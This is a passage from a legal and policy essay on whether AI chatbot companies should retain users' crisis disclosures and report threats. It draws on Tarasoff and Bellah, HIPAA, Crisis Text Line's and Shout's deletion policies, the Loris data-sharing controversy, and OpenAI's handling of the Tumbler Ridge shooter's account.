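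Separate rules cover whether a therapist may disclose patient information. California normally requires anyone who wants information about a patient's psychotherapy to send a written request to both the patient and the provider. *AB 681* (2009) removed that requirement for disclosures that prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a reasonably foreseeable victim. Section 56.10(c)(19) of the Civil Code permits these disclosures. If the police or the victim need more detail afterwards, the written-request rule does not apply to information that is "clearly necessary" to prevent the threat, according to FindLaw's text of the neighbouring section. These provisions do not let a therapist disclose the whole file just because one sentence in it was alarming.

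States differ on whether a therapist must act on a threat. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to and four that have recognised no such duty.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, permits disclosure of health information in response to a serious threat but does not require it. Under 45 CFR 164.512(j), a covered entity, such as a doctor or hospital, "may" disclose the information. According to the US health department, HHS, the clinician must believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the patient or someone else. The clinician may tell only someone reasonably able to help, such as a relative, a police officer or the target of the threat. The permission covers even psychotherapy notes, which HIPAA otherwise protects more strictly than the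 rest of the file. HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* defers to the clinician's professional judgement about how serious the danger is.

Clinicians need an exception to disclose a threat because HIPAA generally prohibits disclosure. A general-purpose chatbot company is usually not a covered entity, so it isn't bound by that rule and doesn't need the exception.

### Why suicide is different

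HIPAA treats threats to oneself and threats to others alike, but the California courts did not. *Bellah v. Greenson* (California Court of Appeal, 1978) concerned Tammy Bellah, who died by suicide in 1973 while seeing a psychiatrist, Daniel Greenson. He had concluded that she was disposed to suicide and had written this in his notes. Her parents sued him for failing to prevent her death and for failing to tell them how serious her condition was.

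The court treated the claim that Greenson failed to prevent the suicide separately from the claim that he should have told the patient's parents. It held that a psychiatrist who knows that a patient is likely to attempt suicide owes her a duty of care and must take the preventive steps that good medical practice calls for. What those steps should have been was a factual question for a trial. But the judges held that *Tarasoff* did not require Greenson to tell the parents. *Tarasoff* had allowed a breach of confidence to avert danger "to others", and they refused to extend it to self-harm. They reasoned that a duty to reveal an outpatient's suicidal tendencies could well inhibit her treatment. The court still affirmed the dismissal of the suit, which the parents had filed two years after the death. Greenson had argued that this was too late.

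The difference makes sense because a suicidal patient is both the person in danger and the person to whom the therapist promised secrecy. She may stop coming if he breaks that promise, and he can also help her by treating her. Tatiana Tarasoff had no say in what Poddar told Moore and could do nothing about a danger she did not know about. Moore could do very little for her without telling someone.

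In case A, the clinical precedent supports a careful reply on Monday and a follow-up on Thursday far more than it supports a call to her family. It gives no direct support for treating cases A and D the same way just because a classifier gave both messages a high score. In *Bellah*, the court declined to require disclosure to save a suicidal patient's life, but did not forbid it.

### Records that the patient cannot erase

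A clinician who hears Monday's message writes it down. *The Duty to Record* (2025), guidance from the malpractice insurer The Trust, traces Californian psychologists' record-keeping duties to statutes, court decisions and the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which California has adopted. Clinicians generally have to keep a patient's record for years after treatment ends. The patient can usually see most of it and ask for corrections. The clinician can refuse to change an entry he thinks is accurate, and under HIPAA the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. But she usually cannot have a true entry erased just because she regrets what she said.

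One reason is continuity of care. Jensen (2005), in *Don't Fumble The Information*, tells therapists that past suicide attempts and present risk are crucial to pass on when a patient moves to another psychotherapist. If the woman in case A had told her therapist on Monday and seen his stand-in on Thursday, the stand-in would have needed the file to understand why rehoming the cat might be worrying. ChatGPT on Thursday is in much the same position, except that it may have no file.

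The other reason is accountability. Tammy Bellah's parents could allege that Greenson knew about the danger because he had written it down. If Powelson's order in the Tarasoff case had destroyed every copy of Moore's letter and notes, much of the evidence of what the hospital knew would have been lost. So the rule against erasure binds the clinician as well as the patient, and it can protect the patient from a clinician who does not want the case reviewed.

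The law protects these records. A licensing board can revoke the license of a therapist who gossips about patients. Staff who have no part in a patient's care are not supposed to read her file. In court, the psychotherapist–patient privilege lets a patient keep what she told her therapist out of evidence, with some exceptions.

A record that a clinician keeps for a patient's benefit can still reach her opponents in a lawsuit. California's privilege does not apply when a therapist reasonably believes that the patient is dangerous to herself or others and that disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm. In a case summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, one hospital patient assaulted another, and the victim could obtain the attacker's psychiatric records if a reasonable psychiatrist would have considered him dangerous. In *Inabnit v. Berkson* (1988), a California Court of Appeal case,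 a psychiatrist had released a patient's records in response to a subpoena. He could do so because she had received notice and had not objected.

To rely on this precedent, a chatbot provider would have to copy more than the long retention period. It has no clinical licence to lose, and its staff read chats for purposes unrelated to the user's care, such as fixing faults. According to FindLaw, California's privilege does extend to a person who is not a therapist if the patient reasonably believes that person to be, for example, a psychiatrist. But a chatbot is not a person, and a user who knows she is typing to software would struggle to claim that she thought it was one.

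The contents differ as well. A therapist writes down what matters for treatment, so his note is closer to a safety summary than to a transcript. The transcript for the woman in case A also contains the remark about her sister and the sentence she rewrote twice. Patients also expect a clinic to keep a file, whereas she chose a mode that its maker presents as leaving no history. I think the clinical record is a reasonable precedent for a short, factual note that the user knows about and can correct, but a poor one for a hidden archive of everything she typed.

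### Should AI companies have a duty to protect?

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that chatbot companies should have a limited duty to warn. Companies already run classifiers that flag dangerous conversations, so they sometimes have the kind of special knowledge that the duty in *Tarasoff* was based on. They also owe users much weaker confidentiality than therapists owe patients, which makes a warning easier to justify. Under such a duty, courts could ask the familiar negligence question of whether the company did enough with what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

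In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior proposes a narrow duty. It would begin only after an automated system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it, and would apply first to the most serious and credible threats. In the longer article, she is also open to covering self-harm, perhaps through warnings to the authorities or to a contact the user has named. That goes further than the California court went in *Bellah*, which involved a human psychiatrist.

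Ryan Calo, a co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, is more tentative. In the lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), he points out that therapists must warn a person they know will get hurt, and wonders whether the same would be appropriate where someone uses a chatbot as a substitute for a therapist. On this view, the duty would depend on how a person uses the product. A company might have this duty when a user confides in the chatbot every night, but not when another user only asks about spreadsheets, and it would have to read much of both users' conversations to tell the difference.

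There is some precedent for applying *Tarasoff* beyond therapy. The Los Angeles Times' *Doctor-Patient Secrecy Has Its Limits* reported that California's attorney general relied on it in a 1985 advisory opinion that structural engineers must warn people about a building at imminent risk of collapse. But predicting what a person will do is much harder than judging whether an inspected building will collapse.

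The main legal obstacle to applying Tarasoff to OpenAI is the lack of a professional relationship. A therapist examines a patient, takes on her care and can change her treatment. OpenAI, which denies being anyone's therapist, supplies software to people it has never met. Under the 1976 reasoning, a court could see it as closer to the campus police, who knew about the threat but had no duty to warn. Lior would answer that courts can recognise new relationships, and the Tarasoff court noted in 1976 that courts had been adding to the list of relationships that create a duty. A company also has more control over a user's access to its product than the police had over Poddar after his release.

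In some cases, the company's duty may rest on what its chatbot did to create the danger. In 1974 the court said that the therapists had helped to create the danger, and the 1976 opinion mentions a similar rule for anyone whose own act creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. If ChatGPT helped the man in case D find out when his colleague leaves work, the colleague's lawyers could rely on that help and would have less need to show that a chatbot resembles a therapist. They could not make this argument if the chatbot had only listened.

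Prediction gets harder at scale. In an invented example, 10 million people use a chatbot, 100 of them will seriously attack someone, and an implausibly good classifier catches 90 of those 100 while wrongly flagging only one in every thousand of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless people along with the 90, so roughly one flag in 112 would be right. Lior wants human reviewers because they could discard many of the false alarms, but they would be judging text from strangers, whereas Moore had met his patient and consulted colleagues who knew the case.

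I am least convinced by Lior's argument from weak confidentiality. A company does break fewer legal promises than a therapist when it reports a user. But the *Tarasoff* duty was an exception to a strong rule of secrecy that protected patients whenever nobody was in danger, and chatbot users would be subject to the exception without having that protection. A woman who tells ChatGPT about an old violent fantasy has as much to lose from exposure as a patient who tells a therapist, whatever protection the law currently gives her. If legislatures impose a therapist's duty to protect on companies, they could reasonably also give users something like a therapist's confidentiality.

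### Does a duty to act require a provider to remember?

Even if a court imposed Lior's duty, it would not follow that a provider must keep crisis disclosures, although a provider cannot act on disclosures it has deleted.

In *Tarasoff* the duty arose in August, about two months before the killing, when the therapists determined, or should have determined, that Poddar was dangerous. They could have met it then by contacting Tatiana or someone likely to reach her, and a careful warning would not have required them to keep Moore's notes for another decade. Powelson's alleged order to destroy the notes did not free them from the duty either, because Moore still knew what Poddar had told him. Since a therapist cannot delete his own memory, the court never had to decide whether someone may deliberately forget a threat, as a company can, at least for most practical purposes, by deleting its records.

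The phrase "should have determined" offers a better argument for keeping records. If a competent professional would have noticed a pattern in the file, a professional without a file may have been negligent. The argument works for therapists because their profession already requires them to keep files. Their duty to keep records comes from those rules rather than from *Tarasoff*, and chatbot companies have no equivalent rules. In its 1976 opinion, the court also accepted that it would sometimes be unreasonable to require a therapist to question a patient about a victim's identity or to investigate independently. Section 43.92 has since removed liability for failing to predict violence when the patient made no threat, so even a California therapist doesn't need to build up a history to avoid this kind of claim.

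A provider needs to keep a disclosure while it decides what to do. If a classifier flags the threat in case D on Monday night and a reviewer will read it on Tuesday morning, the company should not be able to delete it in between and then claim it didn't know about the threat. A few days would normally be enough for this, which is less than the 30 days OpenAI keeps its copy. Afterwards, the company would need a record showing that it reviewed the threat and whom it told, so that a court or regulator could check its conduct. That record could be much shorter than the conversation.

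Delayed threats are harder. Poddar said that he would act when Tatiana returned from Brazil. A company that read his message in August might have decided that the danger was not yet imminent, told nobody and deleted the chat after 30 days. If he had asked for her address in October, the company would have had no record of the threat to help it interpret the request. Repeated signals raise a similar problem. Lior describes a lawsuit in which a father alleges that Google flagged his son's account 38 times in the five weeks before the son's suicide. One flag might mean very little, and a company can count repeated flags only if it keeps the earlier ones. These are good reasons to think that some retention would save lives, but someone has to weigh that benefit against the harm of holding the same records on everybody else.

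If a duty covers only what a company knows, the company can avoid it by knowing less. Lior worries that firms would stop monitoring, though she expects courts to reject wilful blindness when there is clear evidence of serious harm. Courts could apply the same idea to deletion. A company is dodging the duty if it erases a chat because its reviewer has just found a murder threat in it, but not if it erases every chat after 30 days, as it told users it would. If legislators want companies that delete on a schedule to keep crisis signals for longer, they will have to pass a retention rule that sets out who may read the signals and whether a litigant can demand them.

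## Crisis Text Line and other helplines

A crisis helpline resembles a chatbot more than a therapist does. People write to it, often without giving a name, and the person who answers is not their doctor. Some helplines also keep people's messages for years under published rules and let people delete them.

The best-documented example is Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose trained volunteers answer text messages at any hour. Its chief executive reports in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025) that it has handled nearly 10 million conversations since 2013.

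### How a texter deletes a conversation

Crisis Text Line keeps a record of every conversation and usually receives the texter's phone number automatically, so someone who never gives her name may still be identifiable. Under Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026), she can request deletion of her transcripts and identifying details by sending DELETE through the service she used. The organisation then asks her to confirm. Sending STOP only ends the conversation.

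If a texter never asks for her data to be deleted, Crisis Text Line keeps her identifying details for up to seven years, then deletes or anonymises them. It keeps anonymised data indefinitely and cannot take back any that it has already shared.

Crisis Text Line has let texters delete their data since its early years. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022), a technology researcher and founding board member, explains that the service had to store conversations so that one counsellor could take over from another and a texter could return hours or days later. The board also decided that anyone should be able to remove their data at any time. Texters did this with a codeword. Counsellors learned to give it to anyone who asked, because boyd assumed that nobody in a crisis would read the terms of service.

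If the woman in case B had texted Crisis Text Line on Monday night and sent DELETE an hour later, the policy, on its face, would have let her erase the conversation that night, when an outsider would most doubt her reasons. The policy lists many grounds for refusing deletion, including legal obligations, fraud, technical effort and the safety of the organisation, its staff and its volunteers, but the texter's own safety is not among them.

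The policy does not specify what happens if DELETE arrives while a volunteer is still trying to find out whether the texter is safe. Crisis Text Line promises to try to act quickly but sets no deadline. It may refuse a request that conflicts with a law enforcement matter, or when it needs the data to run the service properly, and either ground could plausibly cover an emergency in progress. If it has already given the texter's number to an ambulance service, deleting its own copy won't remove the ambulance service's copy.

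Shout, a British text service that uses some of Crisis Text Line's technology, has a similar system (Shout, 2026). People who want their information deleted text LOOFAH, a word they are unlikely to send by accident, and Shout asks them to confirm. It then deletes the information unless it has to keep it, for example to meet its safeguarding obligations, which concern abuse and neglect. Shout (2022) earlier explained that the keyword removes the texts from all of a person's conversations.

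Unless a texter requests deletion, Shout keeps their phone number and messages for up to seven years after their last contact. Someone who texts once a year could therefore have their record kept indefinitely.

Shout says its staff may look back at earlier conversations when someone returns, to give the best support they can. If the woman in case A had texted Shout on Monday and Thursday, staff could have connected the two messages. The volunteer answering her would not see her phone number. A chatbot provider could likewise keep a short note about Monday separate from her identity, since a model or a reviewer can read the note without it.

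Both helplines keep conversations far longer than the 30 days OpenAI gives for temporary chats. But a person who texts a helpline knows she is contacting a crisis service, and she can use a published keyword to erase what she said. OpenAI has not described an equivalent way to erase a safety summary.

### The Loris affair

In January 2022, Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared conversation data with Loris.ai, a company that made customer service software. In 2016, Crisis Text Line's website had promised researchers who wanted access to its data "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, writes in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* that the promise was gone by the end of July 2017. Loris was founded that November and received a licence to use the transcripts in January 2018. The same person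 was chief executive of both organisations, and Crisis Text Line owned part of Loris.

Before sharing transcripts, Crisis Text Line ran software that removed names, addresses, phone numbers, social media handles and similar details. The organisation describes this process in its first public defence, *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters*, and says that Loris was the only for-profit company to receive such data. According to boyd, researchers who used the scrubbed data also had to sign contracts because someone might still be able to identify a texter.

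The consent came from the terms of service, which texters received as a link at the start of each conversation. Trujillo stresses that texters had to accept the policy to use the service. That is a weak form of consent, because someone who needs help immediately can hardly refuse the terms and look elsewhere. Even boyd, who voted to create Loris, writes that terms of service are not consent. WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asked readers to imagine getting a reply that said their conversation would help build a customer support tool. Such a reply might lead some people to stop texting.

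The board agreed partly because it needed money and had already rejected selling data outright or billing insurers. Some directors hoped the stake in Loris would eventually fund the helpline. Loris appealed to boyd because it might teach more people to handle a crisis, so that fewer would need the helpline. She now says she would not have voted for the agreement if she had known what she knows today.

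Her account also shows how the board reached that decision. It had first approved using conversations to train counsellors, then to rank incoming messages by urgency, then for outside research. Each use was a little further from helping the person who wrote the messages. The ranking is easy to defend, because someone in immediate danger shouldn't have to wait behind someone who isn't. Crisis Text Line says its ranking algorithm, built with data from over 200 million messages, is "86% effective" at identifying texters at imminent risk. It does not define "effective" or give the number of false alarms. boyd acknowledges that the signals can be biased.

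Crisis Text Line first defended itself by pointing to anonymisation and quoting praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. EPIC (2022) replied that the quotation came from a 2018 letter on a different subject, written after a discussion with Crisis Text Line and without a technical review. Nobody had told EPIC about Loris. EPIC objected to making any money from crisis conversations, even if they were thoroughly anonymised.

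On 31 January, Brendan Carr (2022), a member of the Federal Communications Commission, asked both organisations to stop. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reports that Crisis Text Line announced the end of the arrangement that evening. Crisis Text Line said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data and would make its terms clearer. In March, Carr urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

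In her later reply to Reierson, Trujillo says that Loris accessed nothing after early 2020, that Crisis Text Line never sold identifiable data and that it made no money from the relationship. Crisis Text Line cut all ties in 2022 and required Loris to return or delete what it had accessed. If she is right, the practical harm may have been small. These critics did not point to any texter whom the sharing had exposed. But EPIC's objection did not depend on a leak or a profit, so none of this answers it. Even if Loris deleted the transcripts, it may have kept what it had learned from them.

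A chatbot provider that keeps crisis signals for safety will face the same temptation, probably with more money at stake. Its engineers may want the signals to train a new model, and its lawyers may want them for a lawsuit. A promise on a help page gives users little protection, as the disappearance of the 2016 promise shows. A term in the user contract would be harder to drop quietly, and a short retention period would leave less data to reuse.

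Anonymising the signals is not a substitute for either, because it works against deletion. In case C, an anonymised record of the woman's crisis could remain after she deleted her data, as with the reviewed chats that Google detaches from Gemini accounts.

Nonprofit status is not enough to make an organization trustworthy with sensitive conversations either. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants in the Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive chatbot conversations for researchers, so that no single company would hold the data. Crisis Text Line was a nonprofit with an admired mission and its own data ethics committee, but according to Reierson, who cites a committee member, it did not tell the committee about its role in creating Loris.

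### Sending help without consent

Helplines call it active rescue when they send emergency services to someone in danger. They disagree about whether to do it when the person refuses.

Crisis Text Line does not necessarily contact emergency services when a texter says "I'm feeling suicidal". It may do so if she has the intent, desire and ability to end her life, plans to act soon, and cannot or will not calm the situation safely. Shout first tries to agree a safety plan with the texter. If that fails and someone's life is at imminent risk, a qualified mental health professional, rather than the volunteer, may pass on the texter's details. A second judgement from someone with more training is sensible because the volunteer has just spent an hour with a frightened person.

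The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the US national service, takes broadly the same position. Its counsellors are supposed to try the least invasive option first and work with the caller on a plan. They may send help without the caller's consent if she is at imminent risk and will not or cannot help keep herself safe. The reasoning is that a suicidal crisis often passes, and a person who survives it can reconsider. The Lifeline has said that fewer than 2% of its calls lead to emergency services, some of them with the caller's agreement. It took 11.1 million calls in its first three years (Carr, 2025, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*), so 2% would be about 220,000 calls.

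Samaritans, which runs a helpline in Britain and Ireland, gives more weight to the caller's right to decide. Its volunteers can offer to call an ambulance, but they normally respect a refusal from someone able to make her own decisions. They make exceptions, for example when a caller is losing consciousness. The charity reasons that people talk more openly when they keep control of what happens next. Its short-lived Radar app, which scanned Twitter for signs of distress, was hard to reconcile with that idea.

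Trans Lifeline, a North American service run by and for transgender people, will not call the police or emergency services without the caller's consent. It argues that police contact and forced hospitalisation can endanger trans callers, and that fear of both keeps people from calling or telling the truth. Saltz and Leibowicz heard similar fears from people who had been through suicidal crises.

Under Trans Lifeline's policy, a caller may die whom an ambulance would have reached in time, but under a policy of rescue, someone may die because they were afraid to call. Helplines cannot count the people who stayed silent, and they often don't know how a rescue ended. As boyd writes, emergency responders do not necessarily tell Crisis Text Line whether a texter survived the night, so it relies on hearing from the texter again. Comparing deaths among the services' callers would not show which policy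 saves more lives, because different people call each service.

Even the most interventionist of these policies, like the duty in *Tarasoff*, gives little support for keeping records for long, because an emergency usually lasts only hours. The seven-year records serve other purposes, such as continuity, quality reviews and legal claims.

### What a chatbot company could copy

Chatbot providers could easily copy the deletion keyword. A user could type one published word, confirm it, and have the company erase the chat, any saved memory made from it and any safety summary. At present, users have to find several settings, and some traces may not appear in any of them. A provider could still set a short delay for safety if it told users how long the delay was and what it kept in the meantime. Shout's exception for safeguarding duties is a reasonable model for case D, where the person who asks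 for deletion is not the person in danger.

A written threshold for contacting outsiders would also carry over, but a reviewer could not apply it as a helpline counsellor does, because Crisis Text Line's criteria depend on answers to questions. A counsellor can ask whether the texter has a plan, learn that the texter's sister is on the way, and decide against calling an ambulance. A reviewer who reads a chat the next day has only the text. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a pioneer of suicide prevention, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A stored "high risk" label is therefore a poor reason to send someone to a user's home, though it may be reason enough to ask how the user is.

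A chatbot can ask that question itself. One stakeholder suggested to Saltz and Leibowicz that chatbots could act like the "gatekeepers" in a common helpline method, ordinary people who learn to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer her to it. A chatbot could do all this without keeping a record after the conversation ends. But models may be worst at inviting people to keep talking, which is what counsellors do best. In a 2025 study cited in the primer, Judd and colleagues found that one open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk built up. When Crisis Text Line's board considered automating some conversations, boyd insisted that humans should keep having them.

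A chatbot's referral also differs in that it usually displays a number and leaves the user to make contact. In what clinicians call a warm handoff, one provider introduces the person directly to the next. Research on adolescents with depression and anxiety found this significantly more effective than an electronic referral. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected users at risk of suicide directly to human support. OpenAI's Trusted Contact comes closer because it can alert someone the user has named in advance, but that person may not be a trained counsellor.

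A saved note could help here if the user controlled it. On Thursday the chatbot could offer to connect her to a helpline and, with her permission, pass on two sentences about Monday so she didn't have to start over. If she said no, it could still give her the number, and the helpline would learn only what she chose to tell it.

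## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and referral to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but it had not made a referral, which means notifying the police or another authority about a user without being asked. Helplines mostly call emergency services to save the person who contacted them, but in this case the user was a danger to other people.

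### From the ban to the shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account and staff reviewed it. OpenAI closed the account but decided not to tell the police. It later said this was because it had found no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot her mother and brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, according to Gulf News' *British Columbia sues OpenAI over Canada school shooting*.

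The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended going to the police, and that company leaders vetoed this. The plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. That denial doesn't settle whether the safety team had recommended a referral.

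On either account, OpenAI had detected the conversations, kept them and had staff read them, but had not told anyone outside the company. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, conclude that the outcome depended on OpenAI's threshold for referral, not on its ability to find such conversations. A longer retention period would not have changed the decision in June.

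Outsiders cannot easily judge that decision, because the chats are not public. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia asked to see them and OpenAI refused. So "no imminent plan" and "attack planning" are competing descriptions of chats that the province has not seen. Keeping a record can make a company accountable only if a court or regulator can eventually read it.

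### A lower threshold

On 26 February Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. The Logic quotes her as saying that under its "enhanced law enforcement referral protocol" OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. According to The Next Web (2026), the main change is that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence before OpenAI considers a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess flagged cases, and OpenAI has a direct contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

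In its public notice of 28 April, OpenAI still requires an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, but says such a risk may exist even when the user has not spelled out a plan. That requirement is hard to reconcile with what O'Leary told the minister. The shooting happened about eight months after the flagged conversations, so it was not imminent in June in the ordinary sense of the word. If OpenAI would now refer that account, either the messages pointed to an attack much sooner than the one that happened, or reviewers can now call a risk imminent because the user seems dangerous, even if they have no idea when an attack might happen. Cheon and colleagues worry about the second possibility because OpenAI would then be reporting users for what they might do rather than for plans revealed in their conversations.

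Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI kept quiet in June because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". Whether or not anyone at the company reasoned this way, a lower threshold for reporting users to the police would mostly add people who would never have hurt anyone.

In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to refer it to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A company that deleted flagged messages after 30 days would no longer have most of that year's messages to review. The review might find someone who is still preparing an attack, but it would also apply a new referral threshold to people who wrote under the old one.

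### The second account

When a user breaks its rules, OpenAI may close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user opening new ones. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Van Rootselaar opened another account after the ban. In its letter to Solomon, OpenAI said that it had a system for spotting people who return after a ban for violence, but the system missed her. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

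A provider cannot enforce a ban on someone if it also honours her request to erase all her data. To recognise a banned person who opens a new account, it has to compare that account with something it kept from the old one, such as an email address, phone number, payment card or device identifier. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had asked OpenAI to erase everything the day after it banned her, and OpenAI had done so, the ban would have lasted only until she registered again.

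A provider does not need her messages for this, though. It could store the date of the ban, the word "violence" and a keyed hash of her phone number, a scrambled value that it can recompute from the same number but that nobody without the secret key can practically reverse. If the hash matched, reviewers would learn that someone banned for violence had returned, without seeing what she wrote. They would need an excerpt or a reviewer's summary only if they had to use the old messages to interpret a new, ambiguous one. So a ban can justify keeping an identifier for as long as the ban lasts, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping the transcript that long.

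Even a short list of hashes can flag the wrong person, because phone companies reissue numbers and families share tablets and payment cards. It may also miss a determined user who gets a new number. To keep banned users out reliably, a provider would have to verify everyone's identity. Everyone would then have to prove who they were before writing to a chatbot about a crisis, which is a heavy burden to put on all users for a measure aimed at a few.

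Retaining more data might not have helped OpenAI find her second account. The company found it soon after her name became public, which suggests that it already held something linking the account to her and that its automated system had failed to connect them. Finding the account earlier might not have prevented the shooting either, since she could have responded to another ban by opening a third account or using a competitor's chatbot. But it would have shown reviewers that she had come back after a ban for violent conversations, which is a reason to reconsider a borderline decision about whether to contact the police.

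The families' lawyers also allege that OpenAI tells people whose accounts it has shut for dangerous behaviour how to resume using ChatGPT, including by getting around a 30-day suspension. If so, the company was undermining the bans its detection system was meant to enforce.

### The lawsuits in California

Relatives and victims, including the mother of a girl who died and a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar had shot, filed seven cases in April. Thirty more plaintiffs, including teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the attack, filed on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. OpenAI has moved to dismiss the family suits, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them. Damages there would probably be much smaller.

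British Columbia nevertheless chose California for its own suit, which it filed on 21 September together with the Tumbler Ridge school district. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, compensation that includes the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repetition. They also name Altman personally. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the province sued in California because that is where OpenAI decided not to notify the police. According to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the province claims that OpenAI's human reviewers had advised notifying the RCMP, which matches the families' account.

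On 18 November OpenAI told the federal court that it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists, who must act on a patient's credible threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The argument has force, since OpenAI has no professional relationship with its users like the one between therapist and patient in *Tarasoff*.

Some of the plaintiffs' claims do not depend on the comparison with therapists. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the families, says ChatGPT was "helping plan murders". If the chats support this, the plaintiffs can rely on ChatGPT's own part in creating the danger. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman, filed in June, also alleges that ChatGPT contributed to harm, including the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September the state's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction.

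The Canadian plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have made a difference. British Columbia asserts that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". This is possible because the police would have had about eight months to act. But in *Tarasoff* the campus police let Poddar go despite Moore's warning. The plaintiffs will need evidence of what the RCMP would have done with a report about an 18-year-old's chats, and much depends on how specific those chats were.

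### What American law permits

A company with no duty to warn may still choose to refer a user to the police. The closest American rules are in the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a federal law about the messages that email and similar services hold for their users. The police generally need a warrant to obtain the content of those messages. The SCA also bars the provider from volunteering the content unless an exception applies.

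An emergency exception allows a provider to give the authorities a user's communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency. A parallel provision covers account details. The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so a provider does not break the SCA by staying silent. It also does not require a company to keep conversations in case an emergency arises later.

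It is unclear whether the SCA covers chatbots. Cheon and colleagues leave the question open and use the Act only for comparison. An email provider stores messages that people send each other, but the company that stores a ChatGPT user's messages also runs the system that answers them. If the SCA does not cover chatbots, its emergency exception would not apply to them, but neither would its general ban on disclosing content voluntarily, so a company would have more freedom to call the police. Users who dislike the emergency exception, and therefore hope the Act does not cover chatbots, would probably have less protection if it didn't.

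### What companies tell users about referral

In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and checked what each company said about referring private chats to the authorities. They started from contextual integrity, the theory that the norms of the setting where someone shared information continue to govern its use. Under this theory, each new recipient or purpose needs its own justification, so a conversation that moves from the chatbot to a classifier, a reviewer, the police and then a prosecutor must be justified at each step.

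The eight criteria for referral to the police were derived mainly by comparing the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, the HIPAA rule on serious threats and California's rules for psychotherapists. A referral is not justified unless it meets every required criterion. A presumptive criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance, and a recommended one only adds protection.

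| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referral to such harm |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referral to imminent risks |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| Judgement based on facts in the chat, made by a human, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI describes human review; no company publishes the deciding facts |
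| Suitable recipient, with self-harm kept away from the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI separates self-harm from threats to others |
| Minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft says that it limits the amount, without defining the limit |
| Separate control over using the chat to punish its writer | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed, since companies cannot provide it |
| Advance notice of criteria and procedure | Required | Only OpenAI describes both |
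| Telling the user after a referral | Recommended | No company says that it does this |

The last two rows belong to one criterion, which the researchers judged in two parts. With the state's criterion left out, that gave eight judgements for each of six companies, or 48 cells. Three of the researchers read the documents independently and sorted each cell into one of several categories, from the most specific disclosure to none. All three agreed on 41 cells (85%), and the majority decided the rest.

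That overall figure slightly overstates how reliable the method is. On five of the eight judgements the readers agreed about every company, often because the documents contained nothing to disagree about. On the other three (severity, minimum information and advance notice), they agreed on only 11 of 18 cells. The readers had also all helped to write the study, and they acknowledge that their agreement shows they applied their guidelines consistently but doesn't show that the guidelines are right.

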